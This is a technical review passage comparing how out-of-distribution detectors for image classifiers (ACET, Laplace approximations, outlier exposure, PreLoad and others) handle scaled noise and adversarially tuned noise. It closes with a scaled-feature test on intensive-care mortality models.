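The ACET result of 0.0% on MNIST is based on images with very little variety. At α = 3 × 10¹⁵ every pixel saturates, so at least half of the 10,000 clipped images are almost certainly all white.

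CIFAR-100 gives the cleanest comparison, because the plain and ACET networks have the same median α and so received similar clipped images. Before clipping, both networks were 99.9% confident on the scaled images by construction. After clipping, the plain network was still more than 95% confident on 99.8% of the images, while the ACET network was that confident on none.

On SVHN, the ACET network still assigned more than 95% confidence to half of the clipped images, although its AUROC was 100 on noise tuned with 200 steps of PGD. The attack missed these images because it started from noise that covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and could change each value by at most 0.3, so it could not reach an almost white image. Scaling and clipping found valid images on which the defence fails, without using gradients.

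### Two classes at α = 100

Kristiadi and colleagues fixed α in advance and measured how well confidence separates scaled noise from real test images. Their two-class experiments used the two classes of each dataset that a multi-class network confused most often. The OOD inputs were 2,000 uniform noise images multiplied by 100.

| Two classes from | MMC on real images: plain | Laplace | MMC on noise: plain | Laplace | AUROC: plain | Laplace |
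|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 | 11.3 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 93.6 |

Last-layer Laplace brought the confidence on noise close to the two-class minimum of 50% on three of the four tasks and gave an AUROC of at least 93.6 on all four. It also lowered the confidence on real images by about 19 to 28 points, so a user who reads the confidence as the probability of being right would often find it too low.

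The plain network's AUROC on SVHN averaged 50.5, about the level of random guessing, but its standard deviation over ten trials was 42.3. In some trials nearly all real images must have ranked above the noise, and in others nearly all below. Average confidence was 99.4% on real images and 98.8% on noise, so small differences between confidences near 100% decided the ranking.

Rounding also affects the ranking. Temperature scaling raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.2 to 45.1, although in exact arithmetic it cannot change how a two-class classifier ranks inputs by confidence. This probably happened because the fitted temperature was below 1, which widens the logit gaps. In single precision, a confidence rounds to exactly 100% once the gap exceeds about 17. Many real images then tie with the noise, each tie counts as half, and the AUROC moves towards 50. This does not improve detection, because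 no threshold separates inputs with identical scores.

### Many classes at α = 2,000

For the full datasets, Kristiadi's group used 2,000 noise images at α = 2,000, more than 70 times the largest median α that Hein's group found for a plain network. They reported the results next to those for ordinary images from other datasets. The table gives AUROCs. All-layer Laplace here puts a Gaussian over every layer's weights and approximates its covariance with products of two smaller matrices (Kronecker factors).

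| Trained on | Ordinary OOD images | Ordinary images: plain | Last-layer Laplace | Scaled noise: plain | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 92.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 95.8 | 96.4 | 10.9 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 11.9 | 99.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 78.8 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 99.9 | 84.2 |

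On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC from 10.9 to 100.0 on scaled noise and from 95.8 to 96.4 on photographs of house numbers. Neither result alone would have shown how much the method helps on the other kind of input.

The contrast follows from the formula for last-layer Laplace, in which the variance of the logits depends on the values in the last hidden layer. Those values grow in proportion to α on scaled noise but stay within their usual range on a photograph. Averaging over the Gaussian lowered the MMC on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered the MMC on real CIFAR-10 images from 97.1% to 92.8% and mostly kept the order of the two groups by confidence.

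A method can also improve detection of scaled noise while making detection worse on ordinary images. Kristiadi and colleagues tested deep kernel learning, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) and trains it together with the rest of the network. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 90.3 on scaled noise, against 2.8 for the plain network, but 63.1 on house numbers, against 78.8.

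Last-layer Laplace failed on ten-class MNIST, with an AUROC of 9.6, although it reached 99.6 on two-class MNIST. The two-class theorem therefore can't be assumed to extend to ten classes without measurement. On ten-class MNIST, the all-layer version reached 97.3 and deep kernel learning 99.7, so uncertainty in the earlier layers, or a differently trained last layer, can avoid this failure.

### Networks that had already trained on outliers

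Kristiadi's group repeated the test on networks trained with ACET or outlier exposure. The table gives the AUROC on noise at α = 2,000.

| Trained on | ACET | ACET with last-layer Laplace | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure with last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 0.3 | 26.4 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 6.5 | 93.6 |
| SVHN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 64.5 |

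Outlier exposure gave the CIFAR-10 network an AUROC of 98.8 on house numbers and 98.6 on photographs of classrooms, both higher than the plain network's. Its MMC on the house numbers was 10.8%, close to the minimum. On scaled noise, its MMC was 99.1% and its AUROC was 6.5, worse than the plain network's 10.9. Training the network to have low confidence on a large and varied collection of photographs did not give it low confidence on this distant noise.

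Adding last-layer Laplace helped less on the CIFAR-100 network with outlier exposure. The network's MMC on the noise fell to 25.3%, but outlier exposure and Laplace together had also lowered its MMC on real images to 54.9%, leaving a smaller gap between noise and real images.

The ACET results from Kristiadi's group disagree with those from Hein's group in both directions. Hein's ACET network for MNIST needed a median α of 3 × 10¹⁵ to reach 99.9% confidence, but Kristiadi's had an MMC of 100.0% at α = 2,000. Hein's ACET network for SVHN reached 99.9% at a median α of 49.8, but Kristiadi's had an MMC of only 17.9% at α = 2,000. The networks came from different training runs, and the low confidence on SVHN does not contradict the theorem, which gives no upper limit on the α required. But the disagreement does mean that a single trained network is weak evidence of how its training method behaves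 far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues later wrote that ACET "does not work for large α". That is fair as a statement about guarantees, but the SVHN network they tested was an exception at α = 2,000.

Kristiadi's group suggested that the architecture and the training procedure made last-layer Laplace do so badly on MNIST. In the MNIST row, last-layer Laplace scored 9.6 after ordinary training, 0.3 after ACET and 95.9 after outlier exposure. If all three networks had the same small convolutional design, as the description of the experiments suggests, training matters a great deal and the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

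### Detectors that use the hidden layers

The algebra of the last region implies that detectors based on feature distance should flag distant inputs, and that the energy score should usually accept them. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, tested many such detectors on smaller scaling. They multiplied one input value of each real image by 10 and averaged the results over 50 choices of that value. If the chosen value is 0.5, the image moves by 4.5, compared with hundreds for the scaled noise above. The test therefore shows how the detectors respond to one extreme value, and is weaker evidence about the limit of large α.

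These AUROCs are for CIFAR-10, using either a fully connected network or a 32-layer residual network. The ordinary images come from several other datasets.

| Detector | One value × 10: fully connected | Residual | Ordinary OOD images: fully connected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 14.3 | 88.0 | 57.3 | 88.4 |
| Energy score | 3.9 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 90.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.1 |
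| Distance to nearest training features | 77.7 | 99.5 | 54.5 | 86.9 |
| ReAct, which caps large hidden values | 71.6 | 97.5 | 55.5 | 81.8 |
| Gram, which compares correlations between units | 22.3 | 13.8 | 61.6 | 70.4 |

In the fully connected network, as predicted, confidence and energy scored most of the altered images as more in-distribution than real ones, while Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all of them. In the residual network, a single bright value did not raise confidence enough to hide the image, so even confidence detected altered images well.

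Mahalanobis distance on the residual network scored 99.8 on the scaled images and 31.1 on ordinary OOD images. Outlier exposure showed the opposite pattern, doing better on ordinary OOD images than on scaled ones. The paper therefore advises against relying on distance-based detectors alone. Using the hidden layers does not guarantee success on scaled images, since Gram scored 13.8.

On MNIST, all these detectors did poorly on the scaled images, with AUROCs between 34 and 65. This is probably because most pixels in a digit image are 0 and stay 0 when multiplied by ten, so many of the "scaled" images are identical to the originals.

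Azizmalayeri's group based a remedy on the fact that some value in the last hidden layer must grow without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Their method sets a threshold slightly above almost all the values that real images produce. It computes how far each hidden value exceeds the threshold, counting values below it as zero, and adds the length of the resulting vector, multiplied by a weight, to the detector's OOD score. For example, if the threshold is 5 and an input produces the values 8, 2 and 9, the excesses are 3, 0 and 4. Their vector has length 5, so the method adds 5 times the weight.

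With this term, the AUROC of confidence on the scaled images rose from 14.3 to 90.0 for the fully connected network and from 88.0 to 99.3 for the residual network. The AUROC of energy on the fully connected network barely changed, from 3.9 to 4.4. On ordinary OOD images, confidence gained 1.8 and 0.3 points, as expected if those images rarely produce extreme hidden values.

### What "far" means in recent detector papers

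Papers on new detectors often report "far-OOD" results, but "far" refers to the content of the pictures. For networks trained on ImageNet, the far-OOD table in *AdaSCALE* (2025) covers four collections of pictures, which show plants and animals, textures, varied objects, and places. *Catalyst* (2026) averages its ImageNet results over a similar set. All of these pictures lie in the image space, with α = 1. The scaling in both titles applies to quantities inside the network, not to the input.

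The rankings in such tables need not hold for scaled inputs. In the *AdaSCALE* table for a 50-layer residual network, the energy score had a higher average AUROC than confidence (88.1 versus 84.1). But on the images with one value multiplied by 10, energy did worse than confidence on both CIFAR-10 networks.

### Which directions the noise covers

Tests with scaled noise vary the distance along random directions, but these directions vary less than they seem to. Uniform noise values lie between 0 and 1, so every noise image has a large component of uniform brightness. With thousands of values, the angle between a noise image and the all-white image is close to 30 degrees, and the angle between two noise images is close to 41 degrees. Independent noise centred on zero would give angles near 90 degrees. The 10,000 rays in Hein's experiment therefore all point roughly towards white, and none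 reaches negative pixel values.

This matters for last-layer Laplace because Kristiadi's group had tuned its prior variance partly on unscaled uniform noise, so the test used the directions that had guided the tuning. Kristiadi's group also scaled real test images, and in the two-class tasks the confidence again levelled off near 50%. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on the noise, but real images, like the noise, have no negative pixel values.

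In the ProoD paper, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) used more varied directions. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 by adding α times a noise image, with values between −0.5 and 0.5, to CIFAR-100 photographs. As α grew, the confidence of nearly every model, averaged over 100 such paths, rose to the maximum, even for models that had low confidence on the original photographs. Confidence stayed low only for GOOD, which trains with interval bounds, and ProoD, which adds a certified discriminator. GOOD's confidence stayed low because all units in its last hidden layer were inactive in every distant region they examined, so its output was constant. They noted that this is not guaranteed in other directions.

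An average over random paths can hide a rare direction in which confidence stays high, so Meinke's group searched for such directions in ProoD. They started from a random point on a sphere of radius 100 around the origin and took 20,000 gradient steps to raise the discriminator's estimated probability that the input is in-distribution, returning to the sphere after each step. They then enlarged the radius to 1,000 and took another 20,000 steps. They ran this search 100 times, followed each direction outwards, and recorded the highest estimate among the 100 directions at each distance. Even this maximum fell to 0, which brings ProoD's confidence down to 10%. They could not run the same search on GOOD because its gradients were exactly zero.

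## The same attack with and without projection

The experiments so far either tuned noise inside the image space or moved it outside without tuning it, and different groups ran them on different networks. In an appendix to their paper on last-layer Laplace, Kristiadi and colleagues ran the same attack inside and outside the image space on the same networks.

### How the paired test works

Each half of the test uses 2,000 images of uniform noise. The attacker runs PGD for 40 steps of size 0.1 to raise the network's confidence, and may move each pixel value by at most 0.3 from its starting point. In the valid-image half, the noise starts between 0 and 1 and the attacker keeps it in that range. In the unprojected half, the noise starts at α = 2,000 and the attacker no longer projects it onto the image space, but still enforces the 0.3 limit. Kristiadi's group calls the resulting sets "Adversarial"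 and "FarAwayAdv", respectively.

The attacker follows the gradient of a network with one fixed set of weights, either the plain network or one trained with ACET or outlier exposure. The Laplace versions were tested on the same images, which had been tuned against the network without Laplace.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with confidence as the detection score.

| Network | MMC on real images | Valid-image noise: MMC | AUROC | Unprojected noise: MMC | AUROC |
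|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 8.8 |
| Plain with last-layer Laplace | 92.8 | 99.7 | 9.1 | 17.4 | 100.0 |
| ACET | 97.3 | 78.1 | 83.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET with last-layer Laplace | 96.7 | 76.8 | 83.2 | 16.0 | 100.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 89.4 | 98.5 | 2.4 | 99.5 | 5.2 |
| Outlier exposure with last-layer Laplace | 89.2 | 98.5 | 2.4 | 25.1 | 93.6 |

ACET and last-layer Laplace fail on opposite kinds of noise. ACET has an AUROC of 83.1 on valid-image noise and 0.0 on unprojected noise, while Laplace on the plain network has 9.1 and 100.0. ACET would therefore be the choice in a test that used only valid-image noise, but would rank last of the six if the test used only unprojected noise.

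ACET's 78.1% on valid-image noise is much worse than the 11.2% that Hein's group measured for their CIFAR-10 network. Hein's group blurred their starting noise and stretched its contrast, while Kristiadi's group did not. The networks may also differ. Kristiadi's acknowledgements thank Alexander Meinke, who developed CCU with Hein, for pre-trained models but don't specify which ones.

### Why the failures are opposite

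ACET trains the network to have low confidence at the worst points near noise images, all of which lie in or close to the image space. The ACET loss does not constrain the logits farther out, where the gaps between a ReLU network's logits normally grow with α. The network can therefore have small gaps everywhere near the image space and very large ones at α = 2,000.

Last-layer Laplace keeps the network's logits and adds variance to them, which depends on the length and direction of the vector of hidden values. In the earlier two-class example, the logit gap was 0.4α − 1 and its standard deviation was 0.5α. Suppose that an attacker can widen the gap by 9.2, as in the example with 3,072 small weights, or by about 7.8 after clipping to valid pixel values, and that the standard deviation does not change.

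| Noise | Logit gap | Standard deviation | Confidence, plain (%) | Confidence, Laplace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, before the attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| α = 1, after the attack | 8.4 | 0.5 | 99.98 | 99.97 |
| α = 2,000, before the attack | 799 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 78.2 |
| α = 2,000, after the attack | 808.2 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 78.4 |

At α = 1 the attack makes the gap 17 times its standard deviation, so nearly every draw of the weights gives the same label and averaging changes little. At α = 2,000 the same attack adds 9.2 to a gap whose standard deviation is 1,000.

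The attack probably also moves the hidden values towards directions in which the Gaussian is narrow. Tuning the noise increases the product of the hidden values and the trained weights, and the directions that affect this product most are often those that the training data constrained. Untuned noise at a large α is not pushed towards these directions and may activate units that real images rarely use, where the weights remain uncertain.

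The two remedies combine well because ACET lowers the logit gaps near the image space, while Laplace adds a variance that becomes large only far from it. On CIFAR-10, adding Laplace to ACET raised the AUROC from 83.1 to 83.2 on valid-image noise and from 0.0 to 100.0 on unprojected noise. The combined network therefore has about the same score as ACET on valid-image noise and the same score as Laplace on unprojected noise.

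The outlier exposure rows show the same split. Laplace left the network's results on valid-image noise unchanged to one decimal place but raised its AUROC on unprojected noise from 5.2 to 93.6. The network's confidence on real images also barely changed, falling from 89.4% to 89.2%. One likely reason is that Kristiadi's group chose the prior variance partly to lower confidence on uniform noise. If a network's confidence there is already low, a wide Gaussian can't lower it much further, so the procedure may choose a narrow one.

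### The other three datasets

The next table gives AUROCs for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100. All-layer Laplace is the version with Kronecker factors.

| Network | MNIST: valid | MNIST: unprojected | SVHN: valid | SVHN: unprojected | CIFAR-100: valid | CIFAR-100: unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Plain with last-layer Laplace | 5.3 | 9.3 | 32.5 | 99.6 | 0.2 | 99.9 |
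| Plain with all-layer Laplace | 69.2 | 97.4 | 9.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| ACET | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.4 |
| ACET with last-layer Laplace | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 25.5 | 98.2 | 2.4 | 21.7 | 1.3 |
| Outlier exposure with last-layer Laplace | 98.1 | 95.7 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 40.2 | 64.5 |

The CIFAR-10 pattern is clearest on CIFAR-100. ACET detects all the tuned valid images and almost none of the unprojected ones, last-layer Laplace does the reverse, and their combination detects both.

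On MNIST, last-layer Laplace on the plain network fails both halves of the test, with AUROCs of 5.3 and 9.3. All-layer Laplace does much better on that network, with 69.2 and 97.4. On the ACET network, both methods have an AUROC of only 0.1 on unprojected noise, and no version of Laplace changed the confidence on real digits or handwritten letters by more than 0.1 points. An extremely narrow Gaussian would have this effect, and the same tuning procedure may have produced one, because ACET already gives nearly 10% confidence on noise inside the image space.

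Outlier exposure never searches for a worst case during training, but it still had AUROCs of 98.8 on MNIST and 98.2 on SVHN against valid-image noise, higher than on CIFAR-10. With last-layer Laplace added, its AUROCs on MNIST and SVHN were at least 95.7 in both halves. Laplace is therefore useful with outlier exposure as well as with ACET, but ACET worked much better with it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

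Kristiadi's ACET network for SVHN passes with and without projection, and it uses no Bayesian averaging. Its MMC was 10.4% on valid-image noise and 17.6% on unprojected noise, almost the same as without an attack. This is still in tension with Hein's ACET network for SVHN, which needed a median α of only 49.8 to reach 99.9% confidence. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, 17.6% corresponds to a logit gap of 0.65 and 99.9% to a gap of 9.1, so Kristiadi's network had a far smaller gap at 40 times the distance.

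One possible explanation is that Kristiadi's network resembles GOOD, whose last hidden layer was inactive in the distant regions that Meinke's group examined. Its output would then be nearly constant along the directions that uniform noise covers. PGD would have no gradient to follow there, so the perfect AUROC under attack would add no evidence beyond the perfect AUROC without an attack. The result is also weak evidence about other directions.

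### How much the attack adds far from the data

The attack in the unprojected half is much weaker than its settings suggest. At α = 2,000, the pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000, and the attacker can change each by at most 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise lies about 64,000 from the origin in Euclidean distance, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.3 × √3,072 = 16.6, which changes its direction by no more than 0.015 degrees. In the valid-image half, the noise is only 32 from the origin, so a move of 16.6 can turn it by about 30 degrees before clipping.

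The scores match this geometry. The next table compares CIFAR-10 noise with and without the attack. The figures for unattacked noise at α = 1 come from the later paper in which Kristiadi and colleagues proposed the infinite-feature extension. Both papers appear to use the same plain network, because its MMC is identical in both on house numbers (62.5%) and on classrooms (74.5%). The Laplace versions differ slightly.

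| Noise | Plain: MMC | Plain: AUROC | Last-layer Laplace: MMC | Last-layer Laplace: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, no attack | 64.7 | 96.7 | 39.1 | 98.8 |
| α = 1, attacked and clipped | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 9.1 |
| α = 2,000, no attack | 98.7 | 10.9 | 17.4 | 100.0 |
| α = 2,000, attacked | 99.5 | 8.8 | 17.4 | 100.0 |

In the image space, the attack lowered the AUROC by 96.7 points for the plain network and by about 90 for Laplace. At α = 2,000 it lowered the AUROC by 2.1 points for the plain network and did not change it for Laplace. Last-layer Laplace showed the same pattern on the other datasets. Its MMC was 27.5% on SVHN and 5.9% on CIFAR-100, both with and without the attack.

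All-layer Laplace changed more in a few cases. Its AUROC fell from 84.2 to 80.8 on the plain CIFAR-100 network and from 33.5 to 27.2 on the CIFAR-100 network with outlier exposure. The attack may have caused these drops, but the method averages only 20 random draws, and the standard deviations over repeated trials were 0.8 to 2.2 points.

The attack had little effect on the plain network because the network's MMC was already 98.7%. Its confidence was clearly below 100% on only some of the images, presumably because two classes had almost equal slopes in that direction. The attacker can change a logit gap by only a bounded amount, but that is enough to bring the confidence close to 100% when the gap is close to zero. On the remaining images the confidence was already close to 100%, so the attack could barely raise it.

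On many of those images, the attack may not have moved the pixels at all. The gradient of the log of the winning probability is a sum over the other classes, with each term multiplied by that class's probability. In single precision, a probability rounds to exactly 0 once its logit is about 100 below the largest. If this happens for every other class, the gradient and its sign are zero, so a PGD step leaves the image unchanged. Whether this happened depends on the size of the logit gaps and on the code, which may use a different objective.

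The unprojected half therefore nearly repeats the unattacked test at α = 2,000. The opposite failures of ACET and Laplace do not depend on the second attack, because ACET's AUROC on scaled CIFAR-10 noise was already 0.0 without it. The finding does require the attack in the valid-image half.

Images tuned against the plain network gave the Laplace version an AUROC of 9.1 on valid-image noise. An attacker who targeted the Laplace version directly could use the same images or better ones, so its true worst case is at least as bad. Laplace's AUROC of 100.0 on unprojected noise is weaker evidence, because the attack was designed for another model and had almost no room to adjust the noise.

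### Why a stronger test has to search over directions

Attacking the Laplace model would not fix the unprojected half if ε stayed at 0.3. The earlier formula for the two-class limit of the Laplace confidence contains the trained last-layer weights μ, their covariance Σ and the rate u at which the hidden values grow with α. Doubling u does not change the limit, which therefore depends only on the ray's direction, so an attacker can raise it only by changing that direction. Moving a distant input by 0.3 per pixel hardly changes its direction, so it hardly changes u or the limit.

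Suppose a network has two hidden units, both with a trained weight of 1. The weights are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 2 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second. The last-layer confidence far from the data then depends heavily on which units grow along the ray.

| Growth of the two hidden values, u | Limit of the confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), only the uncertain unit | 69.0 |
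| (1, 1), both equally | 83.0 |
| (0, 1), only the well-determined unit | 99.97 |

A tester whose noise always drives both units equally measures 83.0% at every large α. A small attack around those points will find nothing above 83.0%, apart from tiny changes, although another direction gives near certainty. The highest limit over all possible u has an exact form,

logistic( √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) / √(π/8) ), reached when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ

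This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is at least as tight as the bound in the Kristiadi group's theorem, which uses only the length of μ and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the example, the exact maximum is 99.97% and the theorem's bound is 99.999%. The formula assumes that growth is possible in every direction. But a ReLU layer's outputs cannot be negative, and the earlier layers restrict them further, so the worst direction that an actual input can produce may be much less harmful, and finding it requires a search.

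The 2,000 uniform noise images cover few directions, and Kristiadi's group tuned the prior variance partly on the same kind of noise. A good score without projection is therefore weak evidence of how the detector performs in the worst direction.

The tuned noise images from the valid-image half are candidate directions for a better test. If a network has no biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies all its hidden values and logits by α, so each draw of the weights predicts the same label for every positive α. Suppose the averaged confidence on a tuned noise image is 99.7%. At most 0.6% of draws can give the winning class 50% or less, because each such draw is at least 50 percentage points short of certainty. At least 99.4% of draws therefore predict that class for the image multiplied by any positive α. The Laplace version's confidence far from the data in that direction would then be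 at least 99.4%, so a model that fails on valid-image noise would also fail far from the data.

Real networks have biases, and the measurements by Kristiadi et al. suggest that these matter a great deal. The second part of their theorem states that, in networks without biases, the confidence beyond some distance approaches its limit from below. In their two-class experiments on scaled test images, the confidence instead fell from its usual level (between 67% and 81% on average) towards 50% as α grew. A direction with high confidence at α = 1 can therefore have low confidence at α = 2,000, so the bias-free argument does not prove that Laplace fails. It does suggest testing the 2,000 tuned valid images multiplied by α. Measuring the Laplace confidence on them would take a single pass through the data, but Kristiadi et al. do not report such a test.

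A fuller search could keep the ratio of ε to α fixed. At α = 2,000, an allowed change of 600 per pixel permits the same change of direction as 0.3 does at α = 1. Another option is to use the sphere search that Meinke's group ran on ProoD to raise the Laplace model's averaged confidence.

The attacker would need to compute the gradient carefully. Far from the data, each draw of the weights assigns practically all the probability to one class, so small changes to the input leave each draw's output unchanged. The average over a hundred draws is then flat almost everywhere and jumps whenever one draw's predicted label changes. The approximation with μ and Σ avoids this problem because it varies smoothly with direction. Similar approximations exist for more than two classes.

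Such a search matters less for the infinite-feature extension and CCU, which have guarantees for every direction.

### What later work kept from the pair

Later papers have used the two halves separately. In the paper on the infinite-feature extension, Kristiadi and colleagues again used uniform noise at α = 2,000 but reported no results for tuned noise, either outside or inside the image space.

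*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) improved the choice of directions. It tested on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on a new set, "FarAway-RD", which moves each uniform noise image a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The pixel values of a colour image are then typically about 180 in absolute size, and roughly half are negative. The next table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, so 0 is perfect and 100 means the detector accepts every noise image. The "none"-class method adds an extra output for unfamiliar images and trains it on outliers.

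| Method | MNIST: scaled noise | MNIST: random direction | SVHN: scaled noise | SVHN: random direction | CIFAR-10: scaled noise | CIFAR-10: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 56.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 85.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| "None" class | 0.0 | 99.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

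On MNIST, the "none"-class method rejected all of the scaled noise but accepted 99.9% of the noise in random directions. Testing only with scaled uniform noise would have made the problem look solved. The two sets differ in distance from the origin as well as direction: uniform MNIST noise multiplied by 10,000 lies about 160,000 away, and the noise in random directions only about 10,000. But the method failed on the nearer set, where a network that was still uncertain would have done better.

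Rashid and colleagues' PreLoad also adds an extra class. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden values, while the ordinary logits are weighted sums of the values themselves. Along a ray, the extra logit grows as α² and the others as α, so the extra class eventually has the largest logit as long as the hidden values grow. A change of 0.3 per pixel shifts the ordinary logits by a bounded amount and the extra logit by an amount proportional to α, too little to offset growth of α². PreLoad should therefore withstand the unprojected attack, although nobody has run that attack on it.

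Inside the image space, PreLoad has no such protection. The extra logit is an ordinary trained output, and an attacker could look for noise that keeps the hidden values small and still favours one class. Rashid's group measured an average FPR of 6.0% for CIFAR-10 on six sets of OOD inputs, including uniform and smoothed noise, but did not test an attack. They left training on adversarial examples to future work. PreLoad is therefore another method with a strong result far from the data but no measured result on adversarial noise within the image space.

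Other researchers have used the attack without the distance. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used small pixel changes to make strong detectors accept OOD images and reject in-distribution ones. He tested a confidence-based detector and two Mahalanobis detectors, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the OOD data. Combining several detectors or using a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance helped, but even detectors built on large models pretrained on images and text remained vulnerable.

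*Attacking Bayes* (2024) evaluates four ways to approximate the distribution over a Bayesian network's weights. One of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, samples from that distribution and serves as the reference method. Simple PGD attacks broke all four. The paper also reports errors in the code behind earlier claims that Bayesian networks are inherently robust, and concludes that there is no evidence for such robustness. The failure of even the reference method makes it less likely that last-layer Laplace fails on valid-image noise merely because it uses a crude Gaussian over one layer.

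Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, provide an attack on the averaged prediction itself, which the paired test lacked. The attacker picks a quantity that can be written as an average over the model's predictions, such as the probability of one class, and minimises the squared difference between it and a target value. The gradient is the product of two averages, the current difference from the target and the rate at which the quantity changes with the input. Arce and colleagues estimate these averages from independent samples of the weights, because reusing one sample would bias the product. The attack requires only the ability to sample from the model, so it applies to Laplace methods as well as to others.

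With the probability of one class as the quantity and 1 as the target, this would become an attack that raises the Laplace confidence. Arce's group keep the changed input within a fixed straight-line distance ε of the original, which suits the valid-image half. Far from the data, a fixed ε would again barely change the input's direction, and an estimate from sampled weights would have the problem of flat averages described above. The sphere search with a smooth approximation remains the more promising test far from the data, but none of these papers runs it on a Laplace model.

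## Tabular data, unscaled inputs and the case for testing image classifiers this way

A tester can reject noise at α = 2,000 without any detector. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the loading code divides it by 255, so every loaded value lies between 0 and 1. One line of code that rejects any input with a value outside that range would catch every noise image in the unprojected half of the paired test and reject no correctly loaded picture. With this check, the ACET networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would match ACET with last-layer Laplace to within 0.1 AUROC points in both halves, so on images Laplace adds almost nothing to ACET in this test that a range check would not.

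Realistic OOD images still need a lot of work. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. An object from one of the thousand ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the images in a set of photographs of places and in 57.0% of those in a set of photographs of species. A perfect detector would accept about 95% of the images containing such objects at the usual threshold, so its measured FPR on the species photographs would be about 54%. Removing the mislabelled images from the species set lowered the FPR of a vision transformer by 25.6% with confidence as the score and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

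The point about effort is weaker than it looks. The scaled-noise test takes only some random numbers, a multiplication and one pass through the network, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues had to check 5,879 images by hand for their clean replacement set, NINCO. Dropping the noise test would therefore free very little time for tests like NINCO.

Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data "a minimal requirement for any classifier" because it can make a car fall back on other sensors or prompt a doctor to check a diagnosis. A range check can trigger the same responses, so the system as a whole can meet the requirement for inputs outside the image space even if the network does not. But Hein's group also applied the requirement to noise inside the image space, which a range check cannot detect.

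Kristiadi and colleagues concede that their scaled noise no longer lies in the image space, but defend it as useful for assessing Bayesian methods "in unbounded problems". The image classifier then stands in for a classifier whose inputs have no natural limits. This defence is reasonable only if results on scaled images also hold for such classifiers, and tests on other kinds of data give some idea of whether they do.

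### Scaling one measurement in intensive-care records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. The records came from two American datasets, MIMIC-III with 21,139 stays and eICU with 38,072. For each of 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood glucose, they computed six statistics over seven time windows, for example the mean heart rate over the last quarter of the 48 hours, which gave 588 features per stay.

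They then picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. The detector had to distinguish the altered records from the originals. They repeated this 100 times for each model and factor, with a different feature each time, and averaged the AUROCs.

As the scaling factor grew, the AUROC fell to well below 50 for most of the models, when a useful detector's should rise. This happened whether the score was confidence, entropy, mutual information or the spread between several networks' predictions. Ulmer and Cinà later proved the theorem about single scaled inputs that explains this. The effect occurs even without a hidden layer. In a logistic regression, a feature with value 0.5 and weight 0.3 adds 0.15 to the logit, and if the feature is multiplied by 1,000, it adds 150.

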